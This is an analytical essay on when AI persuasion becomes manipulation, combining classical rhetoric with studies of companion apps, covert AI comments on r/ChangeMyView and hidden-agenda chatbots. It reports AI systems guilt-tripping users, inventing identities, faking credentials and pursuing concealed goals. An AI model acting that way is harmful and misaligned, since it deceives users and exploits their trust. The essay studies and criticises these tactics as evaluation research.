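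In emotional decisions, the model with the list used what the researchers call pleasure induction in 45.8% of its replies and guilt trips in only 5.1%. An evaluator who counted only appeals to guilt and fear would have missed most of what it was doing. Pleasant feelings should also be tested for whether they fit the facts. If an assistant makes a user feel relieved about ignoring a friend after a quarrel, the relief doesn't fit, because the quarrel isn't over.

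More than three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative version found it helpful. In the emotional decisions, fewer than one in ten mentioned any sign of a hidden motive, although Sabour and colleagues didn't ask directly. Developers often rely on users' ratings to check whether a model behaves well, but these users would have rated a manipulative model highly.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

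De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell. Five of the apps used an emotionally manipulative tactic in 374 of their 1,000 combined replies to the farewell, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, which shows that a friendly chatbot can be built without these tactics.

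The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion named Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six fixed replies, after which people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how long people stayed on average after each reply, and what would have to be true for the feeling behind it to fit.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time | What would have to be true |
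|---|---|---|
| wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | nothing |
| has one more thing to say before the user goes | 98 seconds | there is something worth staying for |
| grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | the user needs permission to leave |
| complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | the user owes an answer |
| objects that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | the user is leaving too soon |
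| says it exists solely for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | Jessie depends on this user |

The last reply fails the first condition of the test. Software that holds the same conversation with hundreds of strangers doesn't exist solely for one of them, though people disagree about whether an AI can be hurt. The promise of one more thing is harder to judge. Curiosity is reasonable if a friend at the door has just remembered some news. But the researchers took this line from a real app's reply, and Jessie used it whatever the conversation had been about. It is a modern version of the ready-made formulas that Rapp and Dow think Aristotle was attacking. An evaluator would have to read the next message to see whether there was any news.

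Curiosity explained why people stayed for the one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages they wrote in response to the other replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. Many people were just being polite. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated it. The needy and coercive replies made them more likely to say they would stop using the app. The promise of one more thing didn't, even though it had kept people longest. A company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would probably remove those replies and keep the appeal to curiosity.

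Guilt may have had little effect because the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and some felt responsible for their companion's happiness. When one said he was tired of studying, his companion replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved, and he began to comfort it. One woman's companion threatened to kill itself if she left, which frightened her badly. Another user had based that companion on a mentally ill character from a novel, so the app's designers may not have intended the threat. Sixteen interviews can't show how common such experiences are, but they suggest that guilt works better in a long relationship.

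An app's design can also support a feeling that doesn't fit the facts. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular companion apps and found that all five contained substantial dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. They also note that a Replika character's diary reinforces the illusion that the character is active while the app is closed. A user might feel bad about leaving the character alone all weekend, even though it wasn't active during that time.

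Lawmakers have begun to regulate these goodbyes. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Washington and Oregon both passed laws on companion chatbots in March 2026, effective 1 January 2027. For users who are minors, Washington will require operators to take reasonable measures against several techniques, including simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*). Oregon has a similar rule against simulated distress. Neither rule mentions curiosity, the most effective hook in the experiment.

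### A true warning on a checklist

Suppose a gas engineer tells a family that their boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, which could kill them in their sleep, and that they must leave the house at once. The warning is terrifying and urgent, and it easily passes the fitting test because the danger is real and their lives are at stake.

Whether the gas engineer's warning passes a checklist depends on how the checklist defines an appeal to fear. The labelling guide in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) counts any message that evokes fear as an emotional appeal. One of its examples is a warning that large-scale prescribing of antibiotics threatens the next generation. Labellers don't have to judge whether the threat is real. This is reasonable in a study that only sorts messages by type, but an evaluator who treated the labels as evidence of manipulation would classify the engineer's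 warning as manipulative.

Akbulut and colleagues' checklist doesn't flag accurate warnings, so it should usually agree with the classical test on fear. The two differ on guilt, because the checklist flags even fair rebukes. They also differ on pleasant feelings and false reassurance, which aren't among the checklist's eight cues.

Readers may not agree on whether a message appeals to emotion. In *How Ethos and Pathos Appeals Resonate in Reader Interpretations*, Gajewska, Budzynska and colleagues (2026) trained a model on sentences labelled by specialists in rhetoric. Agreement on emotional appeals was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 for appeals to character. When two experts checked a further 100 texts, their agreement on emotion was 0.4.

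The fitting test doesn't remove this difficulty, but it lets an evaluator start with an easier question. Two people who disagree about whether the engineer was appealing to emotion can still agree that the boiler is leaking. They may disagree about how frightened the family should be, so the second condition will be harder to apply consistently than the first.

### Rosa's variant C: a stroke tonight

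In variant C, the assistant describes a stroke vividly, telling Rosa that she could wake up one morning unable to lift her right arm or say her daughter's name. As in the base version, it also describes the side effects and tells her about the operator's instruction. The variant has two forms, which differ in what comes after the description.

In the first form, the assistant gives the true five-year figures, 10 in 100 without the drug and 8 in 100 with it. In the second, it leaves out the figures and writes, "Every night you go to bed without this drug, you're betting that you'll still be able to speak in the morning."

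A fact-checker might pass that sentence, since a stroke tonight is possible. But it makes Rosa afraid of something that is about to happen, and nothing in her case suggests that it is. If her risk is spread evenly over five years, or about 1,825 days, her chance of a stroke or heart attack on any one day is:

0.10 / 1,825 ≈ 0.000055, or about 1 in 18,000

With the drug, it is about 1 in 23,000. Rosa has good reason to think about her blood pressure this month, but not to fear going to bed tonight. The second form therefore fails both conditions of the test. It would also count as an appeal to fear on Akbulut and colleagues' checklist, because it exaggerates the danger.

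The first form meets the first condition, because strokes do sometimes take away people's speech or the use of an arm. It is less clear whether it meets the second. Some of the 10 people have a heart attack or a mild stroke instead, so the description shows one of the worst outcomes, not a typical one. The drug also prevents only 2 of the 10 cases, so even a reasonable fear of a stroke could lead Rosa to overestimate how much the drug would help.

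Fear has a proper use here. *Persuasion Index* (2026) cites research showing that frightening messages are most effective when they also offer a way to reduce the danger that works. The drug works a little, so the assistant could put the fear in proportion by adding, "The drug makes this less likely, but most people who would have had a stroke or heart attack without it still have one with it."

The assistant should describe the side effects just as vividly. If it describes the stroke through a scene with Rosa's daughter but covers the dizziness in three words, Rosa will feel the weight of only one side of her decision. It could tell her that she might have to hold the banister going downstairs, or sit out the dancing at the wedding.

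To check whether the description makes readers disregard the figures, an evaluator could show the message to test readers and ask how many people in 100 the drug helps. If most answer 2, the description has probably done no harm. If they answer 50, it has frightened them into disregarding the figures they had just read, and the assistant should tone the description down.

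## Character: when an AI deserves to be believed

Rosa can't check the assistant's figures during the conversation, so she has to take its word for them until she speaks to her doctor. Aristotle explained how speakers get audiences to believe them, but he said much less about whether they deserve to be believed. The difference matters here because a language model can sound like an experienced doctor without having treated anyone.

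### Three reasons to believe a speaker

Aristotle names three qualities that make people believe a speaker even without proof: practical wisdom, virtue and goodwill. He derives them from the ways in which advice can go wrong. Suppose a financial adviser recommends a poor pension:

- **Without practical wisdom,** he recommends it because he has misunderstood the charges.
- **Without virtue,** he understands the charges but doesn't say what he really thinks.
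- **Without goodwill,** he is competent and honest, but he doesn't care enough about his client to mention a better pension.

Aristotle thinks these are the only causes of bad advice, so a client who believes that the adviser has all three qualities will trust him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the *Rhetoric* explains that if speakers show none of the three, the audience doubts that they can give good advice at all. If they show only competence, the audience may suspect their aims. If they show competence and virtue but no goodwill, the audience may still wonder whether the speakers are keeping the best advice to themselves.

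Aristotle says a speaker's character matters most when certainty is impossible and opinions are divided. Nobody can tell Rosa whether she will be one of the 2 people in 100 the drug helps, so she has good reason to care who is advising her.

Aristotle also requires this trust to come from the speech itself, not from what people already thought of the speaker. The speaker only has to appear to have the three qualities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, even an outstandingly good person has to appear good through what she says. This makes sense in a book about the skill of speaking, since a litigant preparing for trial can improve his speech but not his past. But it also means that a swindler who sounds wise, honest and kind has used character as successfully as an honest adviser.

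### The good reputation and the good man

Isocrates argues in *Antidosis* that the way people have lived persuades more than anything they say, so anyone who wants to persuade should try to be honourable. He adds that a good reputation lends weight to everything a speaker says, while a proof supports only one point.

A reputation is harder to fake than a sincere tone, because other people have seen how the speaker behaves. But it can also lead people to believe the speaker on subjects where they shouldn't. An honest general may know nothing about medicine, and an assistant that writes excellent letters may get drug doses wrong.

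In *Institutio Oratoria*, Quintilian borrows the Roman statesman Cato's definition of the orator as "a good man, skilled in speaking" and insists that nobody can be an orator without being good. He argues that choosing vice is a sign of stupidity, that a guilty mind is too distracted to study, and that a good man will more often have something true and honourable to say.

He also believes that "insincerity will always betray itself", because even the most eloquent speakers stumble when their words contradict their thoughts. Listeners can't rely on such stumbles with a language model, which writes an invented statistic as fluently as a real one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people hardly noticed which persuaders were making false claims.

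Quintilian would refuse to call a wicked man an orator, however eloquent the man was. That settles how to use the word "orator", but it doesn't help the man's listeners.

### Making the appearance true

Aristotle's account can't distinguish earned trust from faked trust, because both can come from the same speech. A definition of non-manipulative persuasion must therefore also require that the competence and goodwill a speaker displays are real. This requirement rules out the speech in Dow's example, which praises a debt collector's hospital visits as compassion.

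It is hard to say what would make a machine's goodwill real. Aristotle describes friendly feeling as wishing someone good things for that person's sake and trying to bring them about. Nobody has shown that a language model wishes anyone anything. An evaluator can instead check facts that protect the user against the same three kinds of bad advice.

| Ground of trust | What an evaluator can check in an AI |
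|---|---|
| Practical wisdom | how often it is right about this kind of question |
| Virtue | whether it tells the truth, including about what it is and what instructions it has |
| Goodwill | whose interests its advice serves when the user's and the operator's conflict |

Competence has to be measured on the right subject and the right version of the model. A good score in law is weak evidence of competence in medicine, and last year's score may not apply after an update.

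To test goodwill, an evaluator could ask a hotel-booking assistant for a cheap, quiet room, then ask again after telling it that the operator earns a commission from an expensive hotel beside a motorway. The user's needs haven't changed, so the recommendation shouldn't change. If the assistant now recommends the hotel by the motorway, its friendly manner is misleading.

### Whether a machine can have a character

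In *Towards an Ethos of Machines*, Martin Hinton (2025) argues that it makes sense to talk about a machine's character, though some scholars doubt this. Aristotle thought speakers construct their credibility through what they say, so in this sense all credibility is artificial. Hinton sees no reason why a machine that produces speech couldn't produce credibility too.

Hinton divides the sources of a machine's credibility into three groups. Some are the same as for people, such as access to the relevant facts. Others get their meaning from people, such as a regional accent, which suggests where a person grew up but in a machine shows only what its designers chose. The rest are specific to machines, including the reliability of the hardware and the intentions of the manufacturer. He calls the people and companies behind a machine its "zero persona", because they influence what it says without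 appearing in the conversation.

The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors make the main argument against this view: a language model produces text without intending anything or representing the reader's state of mind, so the text isn't communication. Hinton replies that they have excluded machines by definition. Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person has the same experience as in any other conversation, and a theory of persuasion should explain it. This is a good reason to study how machines gain trust, but it doesn't show that they deserve it.

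Henrik Skaug Sætra accepts that machines can have credibility but thinks it depends heavily on their reputation and on who makes and controls them. Hinton expects both to matter less as people get used to a machine, just as a carmaker's reputation means little to someone who has driven one of its cars for years. He points out that lawyers kept filing documents that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT, despite many public warnings.

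The lawyers believed answers that sounded credible when they should have considered the system's record. Their behaviour supports Hinton's account of what people do, but also Sætra's emphasis on reputation as a guide to what people should do. For a definition of fair persuasion, a system's record matters more than how credible its answers sound.

Hinton thinks a machine could have something like human competence, but he concedes that its virtue and goodwill exist only by analogy, because it isn't a moral agent. He calls imitating human emotions to build trust "essentially a deceit". If he is right, an assistant can serve Rosa's interests but shouldn't tell her that it worries about her.

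### What people do with a label

The simplest fact an AI can disclose is that it is an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. Researchers have tested whether knowing it makes people harder to persuade.

Early results on AI labels were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI, and another in which the label made little difference to how persuasive people found messages tailored to their personality.

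In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the labels. Most participants believed the label they saw, so disbelief in the labels doesn't explain the result.

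These messages relied on evidence, which readers may judge the same way no matter who wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to matter more when an AI writes in a personal, human-sounding style.

A later experiment tested a more informative disclosure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot always had the same instructions, including one to hide its goal, and only the information on the screen around it varied.

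| What the screen disclosed | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| nothing | 12.6 points |
| that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 points |
| that it was an AI, what it would argue for, how, and that it had instructions to hide this | 6.3 points |

The AI label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI.

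Aristotle's three grounds suggest another reason. People who learn only that a speaker is an AI still don't know whether it is competent, honest or on their side. Those who saw the fuller disclosure learned that the AI had a position to argue and orders to conceal that, which is a good reason to doubt its virtue and goodwill. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the disclosure as a whole, so the experiment can't show which part mattered. They also warn that people may get used to such notices and that a company could write a misleading one.

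Honesty can make a persuader seem less trustworthy. People who saw the fuller disclosure rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people were trusted less when they disclosed that they had used AI. A company that cares only about appearing trustworthy therefore has a reason not to disclose, so developers can't leave disclosure to the market.

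Rosa's assistant might lose less trust than the campaign's chatbot did, because it discloses its instruction without being asked and nobody has told it to hide anything. If Rosa does become more cautious, the disclosure has worked as it should, since the operator's instruction is a reason for caution.

### The invented people of r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly entered AI-written comments in these discussions.

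In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts. The Zurich researchers had used three methods. One gave the model only the post. Another added the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from earlier posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, another model chose the best, and the account posted it after a random delay so that it would look natural.

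Many of the comments used invented identities. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) report that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the comments claimed a personal, professional or social identity and 64.7% appealed to personal experience, while only 3.9% cited formal credentials.

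Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, so the comments changed some minds. We can't tell from these totals how much the invented identities contributed, because none of the three methods varied the identities separately from the arguments.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They said that disclosing the experiment would have made it impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators complained to the university and told their users about the experiment in April. They objected that nobody had consented, and that the researchers had switched from the arguments the ethics commission approved to personalised ones without asking the commission again.

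The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny. It also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that the findings were too important to suppress. Reddit banned the accounts, its chief legal officer condemned the experiment as morally and legally wrong, and the researchers' draft paper was withdrawn from public view. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, a statement by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, also called the experiment unethical.

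By Aristotle's account alone, the false claim to be a rape victim was an effective use of character, since the comment itself made the speaker seem worthy of belief. The added condition explains what was wrong with it. Readers treat a survivor's story as testimony, and therefore as evidence about the world, but this story had no witness behind it. They couldn't have discovered this by reading more carefully.

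Hidden persuasion sometimes has little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave some people a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot didn't pose as a person on a forum, as the Zurich accounts did, so the result doesn't show that those accounts had little influence. The secret agenda was still unfair, because users believed the assistant was working for them.

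### Do appeals to credibility work?

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that appeals to credibility may backfire. The study used a language model to score how much each persuasive message relied on argument, emotion and character, then compared the scores with how much people's beliefs changed.

Among 32 people who talked to GPT-5, more reliance on character went with less persuasion (p = 0.048). The same was true in 750 debates from an earlier experiment (p = 0.031). Argument and emotion had no clear link with persuasion in either dataset. Both p-values are only just below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, and the first sample is very small.

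The finding is also only a correlation. A persuader may cite its credentials after its arguments have failed, in which case the listener's resistance caused the appeal. Moore and colleagues also count "an ER doctor told me" as an appeal to character, whereas Aristotle meant the speaker's own character. Someone can seem wise and fair without claiming to be, for instance by admitting the weak points in her case. A method that detects claims of authority could miss this kind of credibility.

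If the finding holds up, developers lose little by forbidding false credentials. If it doesn't, they have more reason to forbid them.

### Rosa's variant D: "patients like you"

In variant D, the assistant adds one sentence to the base version: "I've looked after patients like you."

The sentence is false, because the assistant has never looked after anyone. It passes the relevance test, since a doctor's experience would be a good reason to listen to her. It doesn't change the argument from the figures or frighten Rosa. None of Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues covers it, though El-Sayed and colleagues' longer list includes false claims of expertise.

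The sentence fails the added condition because it displays competence gained from treating patients and goodwill shown by caring for them, and neither exists. It may also weaken the honest parts of the message. Rosa might have discounted the advice because of the operator's instruction, but now she may think an experienced carer would recommend the drug anyway. If she is worried about dizziness, she may assume the assistant has seen patients cope with it.

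Telling Rosa that she is talking to an AI wouldn't fix this. Simon Willison, a software developer, recalls that Meta's AI accounts, clearly labelled as AI, posted in Facebook groups about having a child in a New York school programme. A reader who sees both the label and the claim has to work out which one to ignore. Rosa might reasonably conclude that a hospital had used the assistant to treat patients.

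A developer could defend a weaker claim, such as "I've talked to thousands of people with high blood pressure," which might be true of the system as a whole. But this would still suggest experience that the assistant doesn't have. Hinton distinguishes having done something many times from having learned from it, and an assistant that never finds out what happened to those people has learned nothing about how the drug affected them.

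If someone has tested the assistant on questions about blood-pressure drugs, it can tell Rosa the result and where to find it. Otherwise it could say, "I'm an AI and I've never treated anyone. Your doctor can tell you how this drug has worked for her patients."

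## Adapting to the audience, and flattering it

Audience adaptation means choosing premises, examples and style to suit particular listeners. A doctor explains high blood pressure differently to a nurse and to a plumber, and she might ask the plumber to think of pipes. Good speakers have always done this, but an AI assistant can do it for each user separately, using what that user has told it. Ancient writers mostly recommended adaptation, but Plato also warned that a speaker who studies what people like may end up telling them only what they like.

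### Matching the speech to the listener

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates imagines a man who calls himself a physician because he knows which drugs warm people, cool them or make them vomit. He doesn't know which patients need these drugs, when, or in what dose. Socrates thinks most teachers of rhetoric are like him. They have collected devices such as repetition and tearful appeals but can't say which listeners each one suits.

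A real art of rhetoric would need four things:

1. a description of the soul, including whether it comes in one kind or several
2. an account of what affects each kind, and how
3. a classification of speeches, matched to the kinds of soul, with an explanation of why each match works
4. practice in recognising the kinds in real people, and in knowing when to speak and when to keep quiet

Socrates also requires that speakers know the truth about their subject and try to please the gods before other people. A reader who doesn't share his religion can still take the second requirement to mean that the audience's approval isn't the highest standard.

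Plato also complains that a written text is the same for every reader and can't answer questions. A chatbot can adapt to its reader and answer questions, so in this one respect it is closer to his ideal than a book is.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* roughly classifies listeners. He writes that the young trust people easily, because few have cheated them yet, and would rather do something noble than something useful. He says the old have been cheated often, so they are suspicious, add "perhaps" to everything and ask what is useful, while the rich think money can buy anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these chapters describe how different types of people tend to respond emotionally, which helps a speaker arouse their feelings.

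Aristotle includes these descriptions of character because "people always think well of speeches adapted to, and reflecting, their own character". He doesn't ask in these chapters whether people are right to do so. He does mention that the young are easy to cheat, which would be as useful to a swindler as to an honest speaker.

Aristotle thought rhetoric could study only types of people, just as medicine studies types of patient, because individuals vary too much for systematic knowledge. A speaker who relied on his portrait of the old might expect a 60-year-old woman to be timid and ungenerous. An assistant that remembers months of conversation with her is less limited, because it can look at what she has already said or ask her what she is like.

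Cicero's advice is less controversial. Quintilian quotes him as saying that "one single style of oratory is not suited to every case", or to every audience, speaker or occasion. Quintilian himself recommends simpler language for a judge who is a soldier or a countryman and might not follow the argument otherwise. Adapting this way helps a listener understand the same case that a learned judge would hear.

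### The cook and the doctor

In the *Gorgias*, Plato objects to speakers who adapt what they say to please their listeners. Socrates names four arts that look after the body and the soul, and says that each has an imitation that is a form of flattery.

| Purpose | Real art | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| keeping the body in good condition | gymnastics | cosmetics and fine clothes |
| curing the body | medicine | cookery |
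| keeping the soul in good condition | legislation | sophistry |
| curing the soul | justice | rhetoric |

Plato's Socrates says that rhetoric is to justice as cookery is to medicine. The cook pretends to know which foods are best for the body but knows only which ones people enjoy. Flattery, in Plato's sense, is speech that aims at the hearer's pleasure instead of the hearer's good. Socrates calls it a knack because its practitioners can't explain why their methods work.

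He then imagines a cook and a doctor competing before a jury of children, who must decide which of the two understands food. The doctor would starve, because the children would choose the food they like and believe they had judged which food is good for them.

The *Phaedrus* and the *Gorgias* are easier to reconcile than they look. A doctor who puts a child's medicine in honey has studied the child's tastes as carefully as the cook who serves only honey, but she uses the honey to get the medicine down. Giving pleasure isn't wrong in itself, so a speaker who makes a dull subject enjoyable hasn't flattered anyone.

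Plato's standard also has a weakness, because it assumes that somebody knows what is good for the listener. A doctor may know that a child needs the medicine, but Rosa could sensibly take her drug or refuse it. In a case like hers, the listener's good has to include making her own informed decision.

### Particular and universal audiences

The best-known modern attempt to say when adaptation is legitimate is in *The New Rhetoric*, by the Belgian scholars Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. The book, first published in French in 1958, revived the classical tradition and made the audience central to it. They call an argument persuasive if the speaker claims it is valid only for a particular audience, and convincing if the speaker claims it would win over every rational being. A convincing argument addresses what they call the universal audience. Their use of "persuasive" is much narrower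 than the ordinary one.

Nobody can assemble the universal audience. Philosophers who claim to address it know that few people will read their books, but they think that anyone who understood their reasons would have to agree. Its agreement is thus "a matter, not of fact, but of right".

*The New Rhetoric* also explains why arguments that suit only one group are risky. Suppose a politician tells the landlords in a parliament that her housing bill will raise rents, and tells the members who represent tenants that it will lower them. An opponent can repeat each promise to the other group or point out that the two conflict. Members of a parliament meet to reach a single decision, so speakers there have a reason to be consistent. Chatbot users have separate conversations and seldom compare what they have heard, so a chatbot's inconsistency is less likely to be exposed.

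A single listener can object, and Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca thought that a conclusion tested by objections seems better supported than one from an uninterrupted speech. But they added that a listener shouldn't give in merely because the speaker argues better. Agreement is meaningful only if the listener was equally able to reason about the question and knew enough about it. Rosa can reason as well as anyone, but she depends on the assistant for the knowledge.

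Each speaker imagines the universal audience for themselves, and its inventors admit that it may therefore be only the speaker's own intuitions attributed to everyone. If some people refuse to agree, the speaker can dismiss them as stupid or abnormal. *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) describes a dilemma in which the idea is either too abstract to settle anything or refers in practice to an educated elite who can follow complicated arguments. Teaching notes from McMaster University include the objection that even this audience could approve a bad argument, since the speaker who imagines it may be wrong about what is reasonable.

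Other critics, notably Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, conclude that the theory makes an argument's quality depend on who is listening. Scott (2024), in *What Makes an Argument Strong?*, thinks this is unfair. On his reading, the universal audience limits speakers to premises they believe everyone is likely to accept, and they test that belief by exposing the argument to criticism from people with different views. If Scott is right, imagining the universal audience is only the first half of the method, and an evaluator can do the second half by showing the argument to real people.

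### What a speaker can adapt

"Adaptation" covers several different changes, some much riskier than others. The table lists five layers of an argument, starting with the safest.

| What the speaker adapts | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|
| Language and examples | explaining inflation to a baker through the price of flour | using jargon so that a customer overlooks a fee |
| Starting premises | recommending a small car because the buyer wants to save money | relying on the buyer's false belief that small cars never need servicing |
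| Which true reasons to give | telling a commuter in a hurry that the train is faster | not telling her that the last train leaves before she finishes work |
| Standard of proof | giving an engineer the full crash-test results and her brother a summary | making an unsupported claim because this user never asks for evidence |
| Conclusion | recommending running to one person and swimming to another, who has a bad knee | telling a novelist that a weak chapter is brilliant because she hopes it is |

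All the classical authors would let a speaker adapt language and examples to the audience. Aristotle's method requires adapting the premises too, since an enthymeme has to use something the audience already believes. He would also let a speaker simplify a proof for people who can't follow a long chain of reasoning. He would object if the speaker made people believe something wrong or drew a stronger conclusion than the premises support. He probably wouldn't have minded a speaker leaving out the other side's reasons in court, where an opponent would supply them.

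Plato would let a speaker adapt almost everything except the truth. The ideal orator of the *Phaedrus* even knows when to use pitiful or intense speech. But the speaker has to know what is true before choosing how to say it, so the listener's hopes can't decide the conclusion. Quintilian is more permissive, because he thought a good man might sometimes mislead a court. His limit is that the speaker must be a good man, which gives little help to someone judging the speech.

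According to McMaster University's notes, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca allow a speaker to argue from premises that the audience holds but the speaker doesn't. An atheist could, for example, quote scripture to persuade a church to open a shelter. They also say that a speaker can always choose not to persuade an audience that could be won only by ignoble means.

### Showing the argument to someone else

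*The New Rhetoric* suggests a rule that an evaluator could use: an argument adapted to one audience should still hold up when shown to others. The two housing promises immediately fail this test. But the rule needs careful wording, because some good arguments would fail a crude version.

The test of an argument should be whether other people, once they know the listener's circumstances and values, would accept it as a fair one for that listener. Suppose an assistant recommends a restaurant to a vegetarian because its menu has no meat. A steak lover won't want to go, but can still agree that the menu is a good reason for a vegetarian. If an argument had to persuade everyone, the assistant could never appeal to anyone's particular tastes.

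An evaluator can apply this without publishing anyone's private conversations by inventing several users who differ in one respect, having each ask the assistant the same question, and comparing the answers. Every difference between the answers should correspond to something that matters to the decision. Different needs may explain why the assistant tells a cautious investor and a trusting one about different funds, but they don't explain why it tells only the cautious one about the exit fee.

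This comparison is particularly good at finding omissions, which the relevance test missed, because a fact left out of one answer may appear in another. But it won't catch a false claim that the assistant makes to every user, because the answers will be consistent. It may also fail when the readers who judge the argument share a prejudice with the person it was meant for. In a town where people distrust foreigners, for example, readers might approve an argument that relies on that distrust. The rule therefore has to be combined with a check of the facts.

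### How much personalisation adds

Researchers disagree about whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive. For *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's personality, politics or moral values. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the tailored messages were significantly more influential than untailored ones.

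Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested debates. Their 900 participants each argued online with either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents received details such as the participant's age, gender and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these details had 81.2% higher odds of increasing agreement than a human opponent without them. If two persuaders are equally good, the odds are 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, so GPT-4 would come out ahead in this share of the debates that had a winner:

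1.812 / (1.812 + 1) ≈ 0.644, or 64.4%

Hackenburg and colleagues found a far smaller effect in their 2025 experiments. They tried three methods of personalisation. One gave the model each participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it. Another trained the model on conversations labelled with such information and nine demographic and political details. The last used the same information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any study. The average gain was about a twentieth of the 8.3 points that models achieved when the researchers simply told them to be persuasive.

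These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal details to humans without them, so it combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a person. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over people wasn't statistically significant. That doesn't show that the details made the difference, since the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant.

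The debate study was also much smaller. Each of the study's comparisons included in Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel's *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) involved 300 people. The 95% interval around the 81.2% runs from 26% to 161%. Matz and colleagues relied largely on people's own ratings of the messages, which Hölbling and colleagues warn may overestimate real persuasion.

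Conversation may explain some of the rest. A chatbot that knows nothing about a user can adapt as soon as she says what worries her, so a profile may add little to what it would have learned anyway. A single written message can't adapt in this way. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Conversations also leave room for more claims, so adaptation can't explain the whole difference.

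Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis doesn't settle the question. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, but only one of its 12 estimates involved personalisation. Its search ended in May 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues' later trial against elite debaters has superseded the finding of no difference.

*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) compares three older models' answers to r/ChangeMyView posts with human comments that had changed the poster's mind. Nearly every AI answer expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title, but trust was the second rarest of nine social signals in the successful human comments. The models also tended to mirror the attitude a post expressed, and GPT-3.5-turbo did so more strongly than the successful human commenters.

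In 83% of comparisons, crowdworkers thought the AI answer was more likely to change the poster's view. They were guessing how someone else would react, so this shows that people like the style, but it isn't evidence that the posters would have agreed. And a model that tells nearly everyone "I understand your perspective" is using a formula that makes each reader feel understood without adapting to any of them.

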